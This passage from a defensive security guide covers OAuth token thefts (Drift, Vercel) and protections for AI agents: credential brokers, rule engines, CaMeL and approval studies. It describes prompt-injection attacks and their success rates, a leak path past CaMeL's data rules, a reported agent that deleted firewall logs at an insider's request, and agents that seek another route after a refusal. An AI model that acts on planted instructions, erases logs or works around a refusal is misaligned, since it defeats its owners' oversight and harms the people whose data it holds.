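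The vendor holds refresh tokens for all its customers. SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping attack paths, explains the risk in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) with the "clean source principle", under which anything a system depends on for its security must be as trustworthy as the system itself. A company may guard its customer records well, but once a vendor holds a token for them, they are only as safe as the vendor's servers.

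If an employee becomes suspicious of a service, changing their password doesn't reliably end its access; someone has to revoke the grant. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels tokens that can read the user's mail, except those of programs built with Google's own scripting tool. The policy doesn't mention tokens that cover only files or calendars, so those may keep working. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) notes that refresh tokens also expire after six months without use, but a service that syncs every day or a thief who keeps using the token never reaches that limit.

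### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, offered connections to 58 other products, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows there. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found that the intruder had used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to search for secrets.

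The public account doesn't explain how the intruder obtained those GitHub tokens or moved from GitHub to Amazon. SpecterOps thinks the intruder got into Amazon using keys stored in the code. This is plausible, but SpecterOps acknowledges that it filled gaps in the public record with informed speculation.

From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the stolen tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), judged that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. After each export, they searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. They also deleted their export jobs to hide the theft, but the logs survived.

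The attackers didn't manipulate a model or need to talk to the chatbot. The thefts would have worked the same way if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same tokens.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and the attacks stopped. At first, Salesloft said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for the Drift Email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers who relied on Salesloft's first statement had left their other Drift connections alone from 20 August until then.

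The clean-up also depended on the type of credential. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own application credentials. But customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys had to revoke each key themselves in the product that issued it.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Google's Austin Larsen estimated over 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Google's figure is an estimate of exposure rather than a count of confirmed thefts, although later accounts often omit "potentially". When the advisory was published, Mandiant had not seen the attackers use the credentials they found in the exported data.

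### The theft at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, used Drift on its own site so that visitors could contact the company. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from its logs (Cloudflare, 2025).

| Date in 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attacker first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the stolen credential |
| 13–14 August | The attacker studies how the system stores support cases, counts records and checks the limits on automated requests |
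| 17 August, 11:11 | The attacker starts a bulk export of the text of support cases, which takes less than three and a half minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 26–29 August | Cloudflare searches the stolen text and replaces the 104 Cloudflare API tokens it finds there |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers |

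The attacker spent four and a half days looking around before the export, so there was time to notice a login from an unfamiliar address. Once the export began, no person could have reacted fast enough to save much of the data.

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for keys in support cases, but some had pasted them in anyway. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of the 104 tokens, but the thief had them for at least nine days before Cloudflare began replacing them. Customers may also have pasted in keys for other companies' services, which Cloudflare could not replace. The owners of those keys heard about the theft 16 days after it happened. Many had probably never dealt with Salesloft, the company whose break-in exposed their keys.

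### Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had reached some of its customers' keys through an AI product that one of its employees had tried.

The Vercel breach began at Context.ai, which made a workspace where AI agents could prepare documents and act in a user's other applications. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces it to about February 2026, when malware that steals saved passwords and tokens infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. Trend Micro first dated the compromise to June 2024 but corrected the date two days after Vercel disclosed the breach, so accounts of a 22-month intrusion are out of date.

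In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably stolen users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown, which did not revoke them.

One token belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so there was no contract to prompt a security review. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee approve such broad access.

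According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there got into the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. Vercel hasn't published how the attacker made each of these moves. Once inside, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which often hold keys for databases, payment services and AI models.

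Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read it back. That option was off by default, and the attacker got the variables that customers had not marked. (Trend Micro describes these variables as unencrypted, but Vercel says in its bulletin that the attacker decrypted them.) Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts, but it hasn't given a total. It closed the incident on 16 October.

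Some of the keys may have leaked before Vercel warned anyone. Trend Micro cites a customer who said OpenAI told him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, that one of his keys had leaked. He said he kept that key only in Vercel. This is one person's report, and it doesn't show when Vercel knew about the leak.

The stolen keys would still work at the services that issued them even if affected customers deleted their Vercel projects. Existing deployments keep using the old value when a key is changed, so customers had to create a new key, save it in Vercel, redeploy the application and then cancel the old key.

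### Where each chain could have broken

The Drift attackers stole tokens for many companies' systems directly from the vendor. The Vercel attacker got into one employee's account and had to work through a second company to reach its customers' keys. The public record doesn't mention anyone manipulating a model in either case. An owner can map these chains of access with the same arrows used to map an agent's reach.

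| Hop | What it relied on | What could have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's systems to customers' tokens | One stolen credential gave access to the tokens of any connected organisation | Separate protection for each customer's tokens |
| Stolen token to a customer's Salesforce system | Salesforce accepted the token from an unfamiliar address | An address restriction set by the customer |
| Salesforce to other systems | Working keys in the text of support cases | Deleting pasted keys from cases and replacing them |
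| Context.ai's systems to an employee's Google account | A broad grant that the employee could approve alone | Administrator approval for new applications |
| Google account to Vercel's internal systems | Not public | Unknown |
| Vercel's internal systems to customers' keys | Variables that Vercel's systems could decrypt and display | The "sensitive" setting |

Administrator approval would probably not have stopped the Drift thefts, because Drift was an established product that companies had chosen to install. It might have stopped the attack on Vercel, where the employee granted access alone. A company therefore needs to control which services get access and limit how they can use it.

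Customers' own choices made a difference even though the break-in happened elsewhere. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attackers tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system, but Salesforce rejected it because the request came from an unauthorised address. Sophos (2025), another security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, so there was no such token to steal.

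### Reviewing a new service

By default, Google Workspace lets employees connect any third-party application to any service that an administrator hasn't restricted, according to Google's administrator guide. A stricter setting lets employees use their Google account to log in to an unfamiliar application only if it requests no more than their name, email address and picture. An administrator has to configure any application that requests more. If Vercel had used this setting, its employee could not have granted "Allow All" without help from an administrator.

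Other platforms have also tightened their defaults. In 2025, Microsoft began requiring an administrator's consent for some broad file permissions, except in organisations that had already customised their consent settings, according to Topedia's *Configuring a custom app consent policy in Entra ID using Microsoft Graph* (2025). Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) announced that most users would lose access to applications that nobody had formally installed in their organisation. People who had already authorised such an application could often keep using it, so organisations still need to check old grants.

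The administrator who approves a service should consult the person responsible for the data. An administrator can see that an application requests access to every support ticket, but the head of support is more likely to know whether it needs that access. The administrator should also answer requests quickly, because an employee who waits two weeks for approval may instead upload the files to a personal account, where the company has no control over them.

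A company can most easily refuse scopes for features that nobody will use. If a service works without a connection to customer records, as Drift did at Sophos, the company can leave that connection out. Google publishes a list of high-risk scopes for Gmail, Drive and Chat that administrators can block as a group. The list includes read-only access to all of a user's mail or files, because read access is enough to steal them. An AI writing tool can often work with access only to files the user selects one at a time, and Google doesn't class that access as high-risk. Administrators can also limit an application to specific scopes, so that a later version can't obtain more by asking an employee.

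A company should normally refuse any scope that lets an outside service manage users, change security settings or create credentials. If a vendor says its product needs one of these, the company should assess the vendor's servers as part of its own administration system. ConnectWise's backup customers had approved access roughly this broad.

### Finding and ending old grants

Google's administration console lists the applications that have accessed a company's data, with the number of users and the scopes each application requested. Trend Micro recommends investigating applications from vendors the company does not currently do business with, and revoking access for any application that nobody has used for 90 days.

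However, a recent date of last use does not necessarily mean that anyone still needs the service. A forgotten service may still copy new files every night, and a thief's requests also count as use. The reviewer should ask whether anyone still needs the service, and revoke the grant unless someone confirms that they do.

Ending a subscription does not necessarily end the vendor's access. Mandiant identified one Drift victim that may have been a former customer, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. Secureworks, which belongs to Sophos, had shut down its Drift account and all associated integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts. A customer should revoke access in its own systems on the day it leaves, because it can't check whether the vendor has deleted every copy of a token.

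An end date on a service's access helps when nobody remembers to revoke it. Salesforce administrators can set a policy for when an application's access expires (*Connected Apps*). *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2025) is a draft addition to OAuth that covers grants with a time limit chosen by the user. Where a platform has no such option, a calendar reminder for the grant's owner is a reasonable substitute.

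### Restricting where a token works

An AI vendor's servers usually connect from a small, stable set of IP addresses, so a customer can accept the vendor's token only from those. Drift had published its address ranges before the attack. The attackers connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so accepting Drift's tokens only from its published addresses would have blocked them.

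Okta's experience shows that this works in practice, although it is one company's account and Okta sells security products. In *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Okta reports that its controls also protected it in October 2025, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another vendor with connections to Salesforce. But setting up the restrictions took a lot of effort, and many software providers don't offer them.

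The service that holds the data also needs to check the network address on every request, as Salesforce can. Okta explains in a support article that its login product checks the address when a user first logs in, but not when an application later uses a refresh token. A customer who relied on that check alone would still be vulnerable to a stolen refresh token.

Even that check might not have stopped the Drift attackers if they had sent their requests from inside Drift's cloud environment, which they had already entered. Narrow scopes would still have limited what they could take.

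### What to ask the vendor

A customer can't inspect a vendor's servers, but the two thefts suggest some specific questions:

- Can one employee's account or internal credential read every customer's tokens? At Drift, one stolen token was enough to get the tokens of any connected organisation, according to Google.
- Does another company store or handle the tokens? Context.ai's agents acted in users' applications through an outside service, which a customer would also need to assess.
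- Which addresses will the service connect from, and how much notice will the vendor give before changing them?
- Does the vendor support tokens tied to a private key, and where does it keep the private key?
- If someone breaks in, how soon will the vendor revoke the tokens and tell customers? Cloudflare heard three days after Salesloft had revoked the Drift connections.
- Can customers get logs of what the service did with their tokens?
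- When does the vendor delete a former customer's tokens?

A small customer can do little to verify a vendor's answers, but they are still useful. A vendor that can't say where it keeps its tokens probably can't work out quickly which ones an intruder took. Context.ai needed information from another company to discover its token theft. If the answers are vague, the customer can give the service less data or choose another vendor.

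### The lamp shop's helpdesk and chat

Suppose the example lamp shop lets an outside AI vendor run its support agent. The vendor would then store the refresh token for the helpdesk and the static token for the team chat.

The head of support owns the helpdesk grant and can approve its transfer to the vendor. The chat token has no owner yet, so the shop should name one before anyone sends it outside the company. Both owners need to know where to revoke access without the vendor's help.

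The helpdesk grant doesn't need to cover exports, staff accounts, the helpdesk's settings or years of old tickets. If the shop keeps three years of tickets at 500 a day, the grant currently covers 547,500. Moving tickets older than 30 days into an archive that the grant doesn't cover would leave 15,000. A thief who went unnoticed for 21 days would also see the 10,500 tickets that arrived in that time. The total would be 25,500 tickets, compared with 558,000 without the archive.

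Some of those tickets may contain passwords or card numbers that customers typed in without being asked. The shop's software can remove those with a recognisable format before saving a ticket, and staff can delete others they notice. This protects customers even if someone breaks into the systems of the vendor, the helpdesk provider or one of their suppliers.

The shop should ask the helpdesk provider whether it can accept the grant only from the vendor's addresses. If it can't, the 30-day limit becomes more important, because a stolen token would work from anywhere.

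Even if a chat token only allows posting in one channel, a thief could still use it to post a false message, such as one asking a manager to approve a refund. Staff should therefore confirm unusual requests in the shop's own systems. If the chat provider can't limit the token to posting, the shop can have the agent leave its notes in the helpdesk and give the vendor no chat token.

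## Keep keys and permission decisions outside the model

The invented lamp shop's payment key can still refund any past charge, and a stolen copy works for up to a month. The shop can't restrict the key without the payment service's help, but it can use a credential broker, which keeps the key away from the agent and has ordinary code decide when to use it.

### One refund through a broker

Suppose the shop's agent decides to refund a broken lamp.

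1. The agent names a connection and an action: the payment service, a refund, an order number and $40. The request contains no key, because the agent has none.
2. A rule engine, made of ordinary code, compares the request with the shop's rules. For example, the order must belong to the customer whose ticket is open.
3. The broker adds the payment key and sends the request to the payment service. It takes the address from its own settings, so the agent can't send the key anywhere else.
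4. The broker cleans the reply before the model sees it, removing anything that looks like a key. Some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages, and those parts may include the key.

The broker has to run separately from the agent, or a tool that reads files could find the key, as in Microsoft's lab test. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit had found keys in start-up scripts, project folders and settings files that any user of the machine could read. The new design puts all the keys in a separate container beside each agent. The agent sends its requests to that container, which adds the key and limits their destination, size and rate.

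*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that does the same for API keys and for the SSH keys that open remote servers. The agent receives permission for a narrow action and can't export that permission. Because the agent never receives the key, it can't copy it, which restores the barrier that Hardy's capabilities had and API keys lack.

### Corvic's test of its own broker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the isolated environment where an agent's code would run. In each, they gave the code one connection, then tried to find the connection's key or make the broker send the key to the wrong place.

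The first experiment used a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics. The code searched its environment variables and 12 places where programs often keep credentials, and asked two cloud platforms for temporary credentials. It also contacted two unrelated services and three echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the broker would attach the key to those requests.

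In the second experiment, the code requested the name of the signed-in account from GitHub, and GitHub returned one, although the code had supplied no key. The other results would mean little without this success, because an environment with no internet access would also have leaked nothing.

All 16 probes gave the results the researchers had specified in advance. The code found no key, the echo services received none, and both cloud requests timed out. The FRED connection failed because FRED expects the key in the web address, but the broker was set to put it in a header. This didn't change the probe results, because the researchers scored security separately from whether a connection worked. The failure exposed nothing, but an owner in a hurry might respond to such an error by pasting the key into the agent's settings.

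Sixteen scripted probes can show only that the routes they tried were closed on the day of the test. The researchers did not test redirects or an approved destination that an attacker controls, and they did not try to steer an agent.

They also rated eight threats with and without the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Score without the broker | Score with the broker |
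|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Code sends the key to another service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds the key where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
| The connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages leak the key | 16 | 8 |
| Someone configures the connection wrongly | 9 | 6 |

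These are the researchers' judgements, and some go beyond what they tested. For example, the experiments don't show that people stop pasting keys into prompts once a broker is available. But the small drop for excessive permissions makes sense, because a key that can refund every charge can still do so when a broker attaches it to a request.

A broker stops an attacker from stealing the key through the agent, but not from steering the agent into making calls that are permitted but harmful.

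### Rules on operation, target and volume

The rule engine can restrict what the agent does, whom it affects and how often.

| Limit | The invented shop's rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The agent may look up orders, request refunds and answer tickets | Payouts, deletions and new keys |
| Target | Lookups, refunds and replies concern only the customer whose ticket is open | Sending one customer's data to another |
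| Volume | The existing caps on refunds and customer records apply | A long run of small thefts |

The broker can enforce the target rule most reliably by filling in the customer's email address itself. If the model supplies the address, a hostile email may influence the model's choice.

A limit on payment amounts can still allow a harmful operation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and tries to renew a subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and amount may both be acceptable, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. The rule therefore has to distinguish paying an approved invoice from making a new commitment.

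Checking each request separately can also miss permitted actions that are harmful together, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an email. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that records what an agent has done in a session and refuses prohibited combinations.

Muruaga tested it partly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and banking while attackers plant instructions in the data. Muruaga assumed the attack had worked and inserted the attacker's request after the agent's first legitimate action, so that the results would not depend on how well a model resists. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system, depending on the type of task, and in none with it. A further check against the declared task reduced the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

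With the protection in place, the agents' task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The system also stops only the combinations that somebody has listed. It doesn't check details such as an order number, so the lamp shop would still need its target rule to prevent a refund on the wrong order.

### The Agents Rule of Two

An owner can also avoid giving one agent a dangerous mix of abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to agents in general the rule that Microsoft recommends for GitHub workflows. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session: untrusted input, sensitive access and outward action. If a job needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the owner should use another reliable check.

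Meta's example is an assistant that manages somebody's inbox. A hostile email could make it forward private messages to a stranger. Its owner can prevent this by letting it read emails only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or letting it send emails only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

The lamp shop's agent has all three properties. It must read strangers' emails and look up their orders to do its job, so the shop can only limit the third property, its outward actions. The shop can restrict replies to the ticket's sender and have an employee approve refunds. Approving 30 refunds a day is manageable, but approving 500 replies would probably take most of the time the agent saves.

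The Rule of Two defends against prompt injection, not against an agent's own mistakes. Nobody has suggested that hostile text caused the deletion at PocketOS. The agent needed only two properties, access to production and the ability to change it, and the rule would have allowed both.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, is meant to let an agent use untrusted text without that text determining its actions. It divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The first model reads only this request and writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them and send the summary. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can block private data from being sent to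 the wrong person.

An instruction hidden in the notes can still distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

Newer results show where the protection fails and how large its drawbacks can be. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) adapted AgentDojo so that one agent divides each job among several others. It tested attacks on 949 tasks with each model and set-up.

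| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model might still succeed.

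The remaining 0.2% got through when one agent wrote instructions for another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The agents that read the database and wrote the summary treated the entry as data. But their summary became part of the request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by passing the instruction and the data separately.

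On another benchmark, made up of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the first model had to plan before seeing the data, and the agent couldn't add a step when the data made one necessary. Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), these agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo.

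Peters-Gill and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules on where data may go. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning those rules on halved CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also found ways for secrets to leak despite the rules. For instance, a program can note that a customer is rich, and then correct the note only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the correction and CaMeL never marks the note as secret. An email that depends on the note can then reveal that the customer is rich. By repeating a trick like this, an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

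Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL and proved its guarantees in Lean, a proof-checking language. Their agent, with its data rules always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without such rules. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

These designs don't fully fit the lamp shop, because they assume the agent can trust whoever makes the request, and the shop's requests come from customers. The shop would have to write the program itself and use the second model only to classify each email, for example as being about a late, broken or unwanted lamp. A swindler could then no longer make the agent do anything the shop hadn't planned, but could still get a refund by falsely claiming that a lamp was broken.

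### How well people approve

An employee can judge things a fixed rule can't, such as whether a photograph shows a broken lamp. But people who approve many requests soon stop reading them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment. While 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task, the experimenters replaced the command in a permission request with an obviously dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which uses a model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

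Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the reviewer the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. OpenAI's guide advises against relying on a reviewing model alone to prevent an action that must never happen automatically, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

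People did better in a smaller study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action stopped about 60% of the excess ones. The two studies differ in many ways, including that Yan's participants had far fewer requests to read and that more than a third of those requests deserved a refusal.

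Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group stopped only about 40% of the excess actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions case by case. Of the 148 excess actions that went through, they had personally approved 133.

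*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and found that problems with approval contributed to 105. In 80 of these, agents acted without asking for approval, often because users didn't want to answer hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files, which made it harder to decide whether to approve it.

The software shouldn't treat past approvals as permission for similar actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, argues that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadlines, not trust. It also points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. If the lamp shop's employee refuses a refund on an order, the rule engine should block every later refund on it until an employee reopens the order.

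Ordinary code can decide the routine cases. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a test in which agents needed a person's approval only for actions that failed a policy check. The lamp shop could similarly pay refunds of up to $50 automatically and send larger ones to an employee. If five of its 30 daily refunds are over $50, the employee decides only those. Scammers would learn to ask for $50, but the daily cap would still limit the loss.

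The approval screen should show the amount, the order and the customer's earlier refunds. It should take these directly from the shop's database, because a steered agent could write a misleading summary.

### Tokens that name the customer and the agent

The rules so far require the broker to know which customer the agent is serving. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, gives other systems a way to check this too. At the lamp shop, it could work like this:

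1. The customer logs in, and the shop's authorization server issues a token in her name.
2. The agent's software sends the server this token and another that identifies the agent, and asks for access to the order system.
3. The server issues a short-lived token that names both of them. It works only at the order system and only for reading orders.
4. The order system accepts the token and shows the agent only that customer's orders.

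An attacker who steers the agent would then see only the orders he could see by logging in himself. This follows advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to lower an agent's privileges to those of the person whose text it is reading.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this arrangement delegation. Under the alternative, impersonation, the order system can't tell the agent from the customer. An owner who wants useful logs should choose delegation, but the standard lets the server decide whether to name the agent. The server also doesn't have to give the new token narrower permissions than the old one, and cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one.

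An agent may reach the order system through an MCP server. The current MCP specification forbids that server from forwarding the token it received from the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and to use a separate token for the next service.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If several services accept the same token, a thief who steals it from one can use it at the others. A client with such a token may also be able to contact the next service directly, bypassing the MCP server's limits and monitoring. If the server forwards the token, the request may appear in the next service's logs as coming from the wrong program, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

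### When one agent hands work to another

Even if a token names both the user and the agent, one agent can still gain power through another. In Costello's first ServiceNow test, an administrator asked an agent to categorise a ticket, and a second agent then opened a secret one. The administrator was entitled to read both tickets, so a token naming the administrator would have allowed this. Limiting the token to reading and categorising the first ticket would have prevented it.

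Permissions therefore have to narrow each time one agent hands work to another. Muruaga defines this precisely. An agent's scope lists the resources *R*, actions *A* and kinds of data *D* it may use, and the combinations of actions *X* that it may not. Combining two scopes gives:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

When one agent passes work to another, the second agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both agents' scopes, and it must follow the prohibitions in both. Suppose the lamp shop's support agent may pay refunds and check refund status, while its bookkeeping agent may check refund status and pay suppliers. When the support agent asks the bookkeeping agent for help, the bookkeeping agent can only check refund status. Token exchange can record which agent passed work to which, but the owner needs other software to calculate and enforce the narrower scope.

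In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that keeps keys and permission decisions outside the model. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled an agent that had received work from another agent. When the first agent passed on its own broad token, the attacker could take all 8,100 actions possible in the system, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was used.

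The size of the difference is weak evidence about real companies, because the first token allowed everything by design. More usefully, the second number depends on the task and doesn't grow with the company. But the attacker can still pay a refund if that is one of the 1.5 actions.

### What is in use in 2026

Dantuluri and Sundi also examined three popular toolkits for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none narrows permissions between agents or checks permissions outside the model. None is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add these controls themselves. Both work for VotalAI, which sells such controls, but anyone can check the toolkits' default behavior.

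MCP covers more because its tokens work only at a named server, but it doesn't narrow permissions from one agent to the next. tianpan.co's May 2026 blog post, *OAuth in MCP*, criticized the specification because it forbids forwarding a token but doesn't explain how a server should act for a user at another service. According to Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), the July revision mostly clarified existing practice. For example, it directs programs to check which authorization server sent a response.

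Common rules for tokens that pass through several agents were still proposals. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) drafted a consistent way to name the user and the agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) drafted rules for checking the whole chain. In November, *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposed that agents keep their keys in hardware and act under limits that a person has signed.

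Commercial agents rely more on approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the agents it evaluated mostly asked the user, and that the only alternative was often a reviewing model that users had little control over.

An owner can use a broker, fixed rules or token exchange within a single company without waiting for the new standards. The lamp shop can use token exchange for its order system because it runs both that system and the customer login. The payment service can't identify the shop's customers and accepts only the shop's own key. So for refunds, the broker has to check the customer's token itself and confirm that the order belongs to that customer before attaching the payment key.

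## Detect misuse and cut off a compromised agent

Even with a broker and strict rules, a swindler can get the hypothetical shop's agent to pay refunds that the rules allow. The shop's losses then depend on how soon someone notices and how quickly staff can cut off the agent's access.

### Why misuse looks like normal work

An intruder with an agent's valid key leaves the same log entries as the agent. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. These actions trigger no alert because they appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

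Security teams often spot a stolen account because its behaviour differs from its owner's habits, but an agent's normal behaviour is harder to define. The agencies say that identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because a model's output is random and partly because it depends on everything else in the input. The lamp shop's agent may look up one order for one ticket and six for the next, so a monitor that flagged every ticket with six lookups would mostly flag legitimate work.

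The logs may also lack the most useful facts. The payment service records that a certain key refunded $40, but not which ticket led to the refund or who wrote the email.

### What to log

The shop needs a way to trace any refund to the email that prompted it. The simplest is for ordinary code to give each ticket an identifier and attach it to every request the agent makes for that ticket. If the payment service accepts a reference with each refund, its records will contain the identifier too.

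*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a record of each tool call should contain. A record for a hypothetical refund might look like this:

| What to record | The invented shop's refund |
|---|---|
| The task and who asked for it | Ticket 8812, from the customer who bought the lamp |
| The permission in force | Refunds on this customer's orders, until 10:15 |
| The inputs | Order number, $40 |
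| The result | Refund paid |
| Any agents that passed on the work | None |
| The rule that decided | Allowed automatically, because the amount was under $50 |
| Links to earlier steps | The order lookup at 10:02 |

The links to earlier steps take the most resources to record and search, but they can show where an attack came from. If a hostile comment on an order led to the refund, the link points to the lookup that brought the comment into the model's input.

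The software should remove keys and card numbers before it saves a log record. Customers' emails are also worth stealing, so the log can refer to a ticket by number instead of copying its text.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies advise owners to deny agents write access to logs and to have a person review any request to delete logs.

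At the lamp shop, the broker can write the log and send it to storage that the agent can't reach. Each day, the shop can compare the log with the payment service's list of refunds. If a refund is on that list but not in the log, somebody is using the payment key without going through the broker.

### Three weeks at METR

For three weeks in 2026, an attacker spent AI credits belonging to METR, which evaluates AI models. METR had monitoring in place, but nobody noticed, and METR (2026) explains why.

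In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the agents' dashboard on the internet, behind a Google login. An AI had written most of the dashboard's code, and a flaw in the login check silently let anyone in for several days.

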